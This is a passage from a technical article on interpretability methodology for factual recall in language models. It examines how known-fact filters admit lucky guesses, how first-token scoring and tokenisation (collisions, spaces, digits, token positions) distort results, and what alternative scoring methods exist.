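Adding noise to the subject is a more direct check. If the probability of the correct answer hardly falls, the model didn't need to know the subject. In 22 of the statements, the noise made the correct answer more likely, and the team had flagged 18 of these for prompt bias. In another 37, the answer lost less than 40% of its original probability. One of these prompts ends in "plays the sport of ice", where "hockey" follows whoever the player is. Eight statements contain the word "not", so the supposedly correct answer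 makes the sentence false.

How many lucky answers a known-fact filter lets through depends on how much the model knows and how easy guessing is. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses correctly on a share g of the rest. Among its correct answers, the share of lucky ones is

(1 − k)g / (k + (1 − k)g)

If a model knows 30% of a list of native languages (k = 0.3) and answers "French" for everyone else, and that guess is right 60% of the time (g = 0.6), then 58% of the pairs that pass the filter are lucky guesses. For capitals, where g might be 0.01, the figure is about 2%. The share is also low when the model knows most of the list: with k = 0.9 and g = 0.6, about 6% of the correct answers are lucky guesses. Studies of older, smaller models on relations with a few common answers are therefore the most exposed to this problem.

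PRISM supports the main finding of Meng and colleagues about the middle feed-forward layers, since the peak is clearest for exact recall, but it weakens the claim that this mechanism explains correct answers in general. Its results match those of Geva and colleagues less consistently. The subject mattered more for recalled facts than they had reported, with a drop of 80% instead of 60%. Early information from the other words mattered less, which suggests that their average included some guesses.

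Researchers who have used only a known-fact filter can check how much this affects their results by leaving out the pairs with the most common object and repeating the main measurement on the rest. For the 100 athletes above, this would leave 40, split equally among four sports, and a model that always answered "basketball" would get none of them right.

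## How does splitting text into tokens distort the results?

The capital of Costa Rica is San José. To write this answer, a model has to produce at least two tokens, " San" and then " José", but most interpretability studies use first-token scoring, which counts an answer as correct if its first token matches that of the expected object.

They do this because most of their methods, including activation patching and affine maps, work on a single next-token distribution. To predict " José" as well, an experimenter using an affine map would have to add " San" to the prompt and estimate another map.

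### Collisions

First-token scoring can mark a wrong answer as correct when two objects begin with the same token, which is called a collision. For example, the capitals of Costa Rica, El Salvador and San Marino are San José, San Salvador and San Marino, which may all begin with the token " San", depending on the model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). If they do, a model that has only narrowed the answer to these three cities scores three out of three, even though guessing among them would give the right city only a third of the time. The model could also score on San Marino just by repeating the country's name, which begins with the same token.

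In a patching experiment, collisions can hide an effect. If an experimenter replaces the state for Costa Rica with the state for El Salvador, the first token of the expected capital is " San" both before and after. The patch will seem to have no effect at any layer, even if the model would have gone on to write "San Salvador".

To count the collisions in a relation, an experimenter can tokenise each object as it would appear after the template, then calculate

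coverage = number of different first tokens / number of different objects

If three of ten capitals begin with " San" and the other seven each have a unique first token, coverage is 8/10. A model that always gets the first token right and then guesses among the listed objects that share it has the same expected accuracy, because it would name the seven other capitals correctly, plus one of the three on average.

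Hernandez and colleagues published these counts for the LRE suite. The table shows some of them, with coverage in brackets. GPT-2 XL has the same counts as GPT-J.

| Object | Different objects | First tokens in GPT-J | First tokens in LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's mother | 962 | 380 (40%) | 307 (32%) |
| Person's father | 968 | 400 (41%) | 377 (39%) |
| Person's university | 69 | 37 (54%) | 35 (51%) |
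| President's birth year | 15 | 9 (60%) | 1 (7%) |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 208 (72%) | 194 (68%) |
| President's election year | 18 | 14 (78%) | 2 (11%) |
| Product's maker | 30 | 30 (100%) | 26 (87%) |
| Country's capital | 24 | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) |

The paper overstates what its coverage percentages measure by describing them as the share of objects that the first token uniquely identifies. In LLaMA-13B, all 15 birth years begin with the same token, so the first token identifies none of them, yet coverage is 7%.

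The capitals relation is one of 26 with no collisions under any of the three models' tokenisers, so the " San" problem doesn't arise in this suite's short list of capitals. It could well arise in Todd and colleagues' list of 197. Average coverage over the LRE relations is 93% for GPT-J, but the two longest lists, mothers and fathers, have the lowest coverage, presumably because many parents share a first name.

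These counts cover only collisions within the list. Even if San José were the only capital beginning with " San", a model that predicted " San" might go on to write "San Diego".

Comparing only first tokens can raise faithfulness but not lower it, because two answers that match in full also match in their first token. The low scores for mothers (0.14), fathers (0.07) and chief executives (0.06) would therefore be no higher with full answers. The score of 0.64 for universities could be lower. Hernandez and colleagues point out that many of the names begin with "University of", so the map and the model can match on "University" even when their full answers differ.

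The known-fact filter has the same weakness, since it also checks only the first token. If someone's mother is named Mary, a model can pass by guessing a common first name. Some of the roughly 183 answers about mothers that pass the filter for GPT-J may be such guesses.

### Spaces and digits

Many tokenisers include the space before a word in the word's token, so " Paris" in the middle of a sentence and "Paris" at the start of a line are different tokens, each with its own probability. After "The capital of France is", the model should predict the version with the space. An experimenter who looks up the other version may find a probability near zero and conclude that the model can't recall the capital.

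A stray space at the end of the prompt causes a similar problem. The model must then continue with "Paris" without a leading space. It has rarely seen this sequence, because the tokeniser normally joins the space to the word. The right token can also change with the prompt format, for example if the answer follows a line break or an opening bracket. Adding the probabilities of the tokens with and without the leading space avoids most of these errors.

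Numbers cause a more serious problem. LLaMA-13B's tokeniser splits years into digits, so the first token of every birth year in the LRE suite is "1", and the first token of every election year is "1" or "2". A map that always returned "1" would match the model perfectly on birth years. Hernandez and colleagues therefore left both relations out of their LLaMA-13B results.

They kept both for GPT-J, where the problem is smaller. Its tokeniser produces only nine different first tokens for the 15 birth years, so the faithfulness of 0.54 on that relation partly measures agreement on the beginning of a year.

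### Single-token answers

The simplest way to avoid collisions between objects is to keep only those that are a single token. Li, Liu and colleagues did this in their work on improving task vectors, and also used first-token scoring, citing earlier studies of task vectors and function vectors as precedents.

This filter tends to keep words that were common in the text used to build the tokeniser, which for most of the models in these studies was largely English. In a list of English-French translations, it keeps short, frequent French words and words spelled the same in English, and removes many of the rest. In a list of people, it removes almost every entry whose expected answer is a full name.

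Even when the correct answer is a single token, a model can continue that token into a longer, wrong answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to each question and let them continue. When that token was the whole answer, the models responded correctly in only 86% to 93% of cases. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, extended "Colorado" to "Colorado River" and "Cow" to "Cowpox", both of which first-token scoring would have counted as correct.

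### The same list under another tokeniser

Which answers pass a single-token filter depends on the model. Sok and colleagues used 13,635 English questions. By their figures, the answer is a single token for 2,042 of them under Gemma 3's tokeniser, 1,382 under Llama 3's and 1,224 under Qwen 2.5's. If the questions were filtered separately for each model, Gemma would be tested on two thirds more questions than Qwen, and the extra ones would have longer or rarer answers.

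First-token scoring also varies in strictness. On these questions, the first token of an answer averages 3.8 characters in Gemma 3 and 3.1 in Qwen 2.5. In a multilingual set, between 56% and 88% of the Russian answers begin with a single-character token, depending on the tokeniser, so a model can be marked correct for getting one letter right. Single-character first tokens are also common in Chinese, but a Chinese character usually narrows down the answer much more than a letter does.

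Tokenisation complicates comparisons between models. GPT-J's ranking of relations by faithfulness was closer to GPT-2 XL's than to LLaMA-13B's. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL have identical first-token counts for every relation, so their rankings may agree more closely partly because of their tokenisers rather than how they store facts. Both models also differ from LLaMA-13B in training and design, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using the rankings alone.

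### Which position holds the subject?

Tokenisation affects the subject as well as the answer. Hernandez and colleagues, like most teams, read the hidden state at the subject's last token. For France, this token is probably the whole name. For Costa Rica it is " Rica", and for a rare surname it may be a few letters that also end many other names.

Splitting a subject into several tokens matters most before the first layer, where the vector at the last token contains nothing about the earlier ones. For presidents' election years, the search for the best layer in GPT-J selected this point. A map applied there must give the same year to any two presidents whose names end in the same token.

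Patching also requires matching token positions between prompts. "The capital of France is" typically has five tokens and "The capital of Costa Rica is" has six. If an experimenter copies states between the prompts by position number, the state for "is" in the first prompt replaces the state for " Rica" in the second.

One solution, used by both Hochman and colleagues and Zhang and Nanda, is to swap only subjects with the same number of tokens. This makes every token position line up between the two prompts, but it allows fewer swaps. Suppose half the countries on a list take one token, 30% take two and 20% take three. Two countries drawn at random then have the same number of tokens only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. Most of the remaining swaps pair short, common names.

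The alternative is to match positions by role and copy the state at the last subject token of one prompt to the last subject token of the other. This is asymmetric because copying the state for " Rica" into the France prompt replaces the whole subject, but copying the state for France into the Costa Rica prompt leaves "Costa" in place, where later attention heads can still attend to it.

Information about the old subject can remain after a patch even when the subject's name is one token, because attention may have already carried it to later positions. Hernandez and colleagues suggest this as a reason their edits, and ordinary swaps of the subject's state, worked less well in deeper layers.

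### How do fragments become one name?

Reading the subject at its last token makes sense only if the model has combined the pieces of the name there. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a sign that it does. In one example, Llama-2-7b's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means "north" or "east", so the model can't get the word's meaning by combining the meanings of its pieces.

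They found that at the last token of such words, and of names like "Neil Young", information about the current and preceding tokens disappears rapidly in the early layers, which they call erasure. They then used the differences between layers to search for groups of tokens that Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b treat as one item.

Erasure is indirect evidence, because the loss of information about the pieces doesn't show what replaced it. But it fits well with subject enrichment, which happens at the same token and also begins in the early layers. Together, the two findings suggest that the model first assembles the name and then treats it much like a single word.

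If so, the best layer for reading a subject should depend partly on how many tokens its name has. The layers that Hernandez and colleagues' search picked for GPT-J are weak evidence for this. They are between 1 and 3 for three of the four lists of countries, and between 4 and 9 for the lists of athletes, musicians and other people, excluding presidents. But name length is only one possible explanation, because countries are also mentioned more often than most people, and the search picked layer 10 for the fourth list of countries, which asks for the largest city. Comparing one-token and two-token countries within the same relation would be a better test.

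### Long answers appear later

The number of tokens in the answer may also affect where recall seems to happen. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked answers of one, two and three tokens through the layers of four open models. They converted the hidden state after each layer into token scores, using a trained affine map for each layer to make the early states easier to read. For cases that the model got right, they recorded the first layer at which the correct token ranked first.

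In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, single-token answers first appeared at layer 15 on average, and the first token of a longer answer at layer 25. In Llama3-8B, the figures were 20 and 25. Later tokens of a long answer appeared at earlier layers. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One would expect this for an answer like "New York City", where "New York" makes "City" likely whatever the question was.

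Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token of a long answer takes more computation because the model has to anticipate the tokens that follow. Word frequency could also explain the gap. Single-token answers tend to be common words, and the same study found that the top predictions in early layers tend to be very frequent tokens. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. The long and short answers also belong to different facts, which may differ in difficulty. Comparing answers whose first tokens are equally frequent would help separate these explanations.

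Whatever the cause, a gap of ten layers is nearly a third of the model. If athletes' sports appear in earlier layers than their universities, the reason may be that "tennis" is one token and "University of Oregon" is several, rather than a difference in how the model recalls the two relations. Pooling short and long answers could also give an average layer typical of neither.

### What happens after the right first token?

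A model given the correct first token can still get the rest of the answer wrong. Sok and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on questions whose answers have at least two tokens, after the team supplied the first one. Another language model graded the full answers.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | WebQuestions |
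|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 270M | 29% | 14% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 95% | 70% | 64% |

First-token scoring would give 100% in every cell. The gap is probably smaller in ordinary use, because a model that produces the right first token on its own is more likely to get the rest right.

The team focused on the opposite error, in which a model knows an answer but starts it wrongly. Supplying the first token corrected 40% to 50% of errors in 13 of the 16 models, and 22% to 33% in the three weakest. By this measure, first-token scoring may underestimate what a model has stored, because it counts every wrong start as a fact the model doesn't know.

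But the first token is also a hint. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Supplying a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in two Llama models, which shows that not every first token helps. This result doesn't rule out guessing, because a misleading hint would also make a guesser do worse.

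A stricter test paired questions that had the same type of answer. The team ran each question once with its own correct first token and once with its partner's, then compared cases where the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. Across four models, confidence in the continuation was higher after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The models therefore had some information about the right answer beyond its type and the hint, but this modest preference doesn't show that they had such information for every answer the hint corrected.

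Answers that share a first token provide another check. For each question, the team also tried every first token that the model considered likely, and counted the question as solved if any of them led to the right answer. When none of these tokens could begin the right answer, the team compared this search with supplying the correct first token. Supplying it solved about 8 percentage points more questions if the token began only one answer in the dataset, 10 to 16 points more if 2 to 20 answers shared it, and almost no more if over 20 did. If the correct token helped only by giving away the answer, the advantage should have been largest for tokens that began a single answer.

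### Other ways to score

The most direct alternative is to calculate the probability of the full answer:

P(San José) = P(San) × P(José | San)

This distinguishes San José from San Salvador. It also tends to favour short answers, because every further token multiplies the result by a number below one. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the probability of an n-token answer. But it can overcorrect, as in this made-up example for the capital of the United States:

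| Answer | Probability of each token | Full answer | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| New York City | 0.1, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The model strongly prefers Washington, but the normalised score picks New York City because its second and third tokens are so predictable.

Both scores also depend on the exact string. "Washington" and "Washington, D.C." are both correct, and an experimenter who scores only the longer form misses the probability of the shorter one. The score for "Washington" includes the probability of every continuation, including wrong ones such as "Washington Irving", unless the experimenter requires the answer to end there.

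Another option is to let the model write its answer and compare the text with the expected object. This works with any tokeniser and can be combined with patching. Hernandez and colleagues looked at some longer outputs but didn't score them. For example, after they edited GPT-J's state for Chris Martin, the model named his band in full as "Foo Fighters" instead of Coldplay.

String matching penalises models that phrase their answers differently from the accepted ones. Averaged over the three English question sets, Llama-3.1 8B scored 38% when the text had to match an accepted answer exactly and 55% when a language model graded it. The gap also differs between models. Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 14B scored about the same under exact matching (33% and 32%), but 46% and 53% under the language model grader.

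A grading model can make mistakes too. A member of Sok's team checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 93% of them. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the grader had rejected a correct answer, such as "1776" when the list gave the full date.

The last option is to keep first-token scoring but use only relations without collisions. Chughtai and colleagues did roughly this when they wrote their own prompts. They chose objects that are mostly identifiable from their first token and left out those whose first token is a single character. They report that these and their other requirements mostly restricted them to categories like sports, countries, cities and colours.

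In the LRE suite, only nine of the 26 factual relations have no collisions in any of the three models, and none of the nine has more than 30 different objects. Excluding relations with collisions removes chief executives, universities and parents but keeps athletes' sports and landmarks' continents, which have five objects each. It therefore leaves many of the relations on which a model can do well by guessing. For relations with collisions, an experimenter can use first-token scoring to find promising layers and then check the result by having the model write out full answers.
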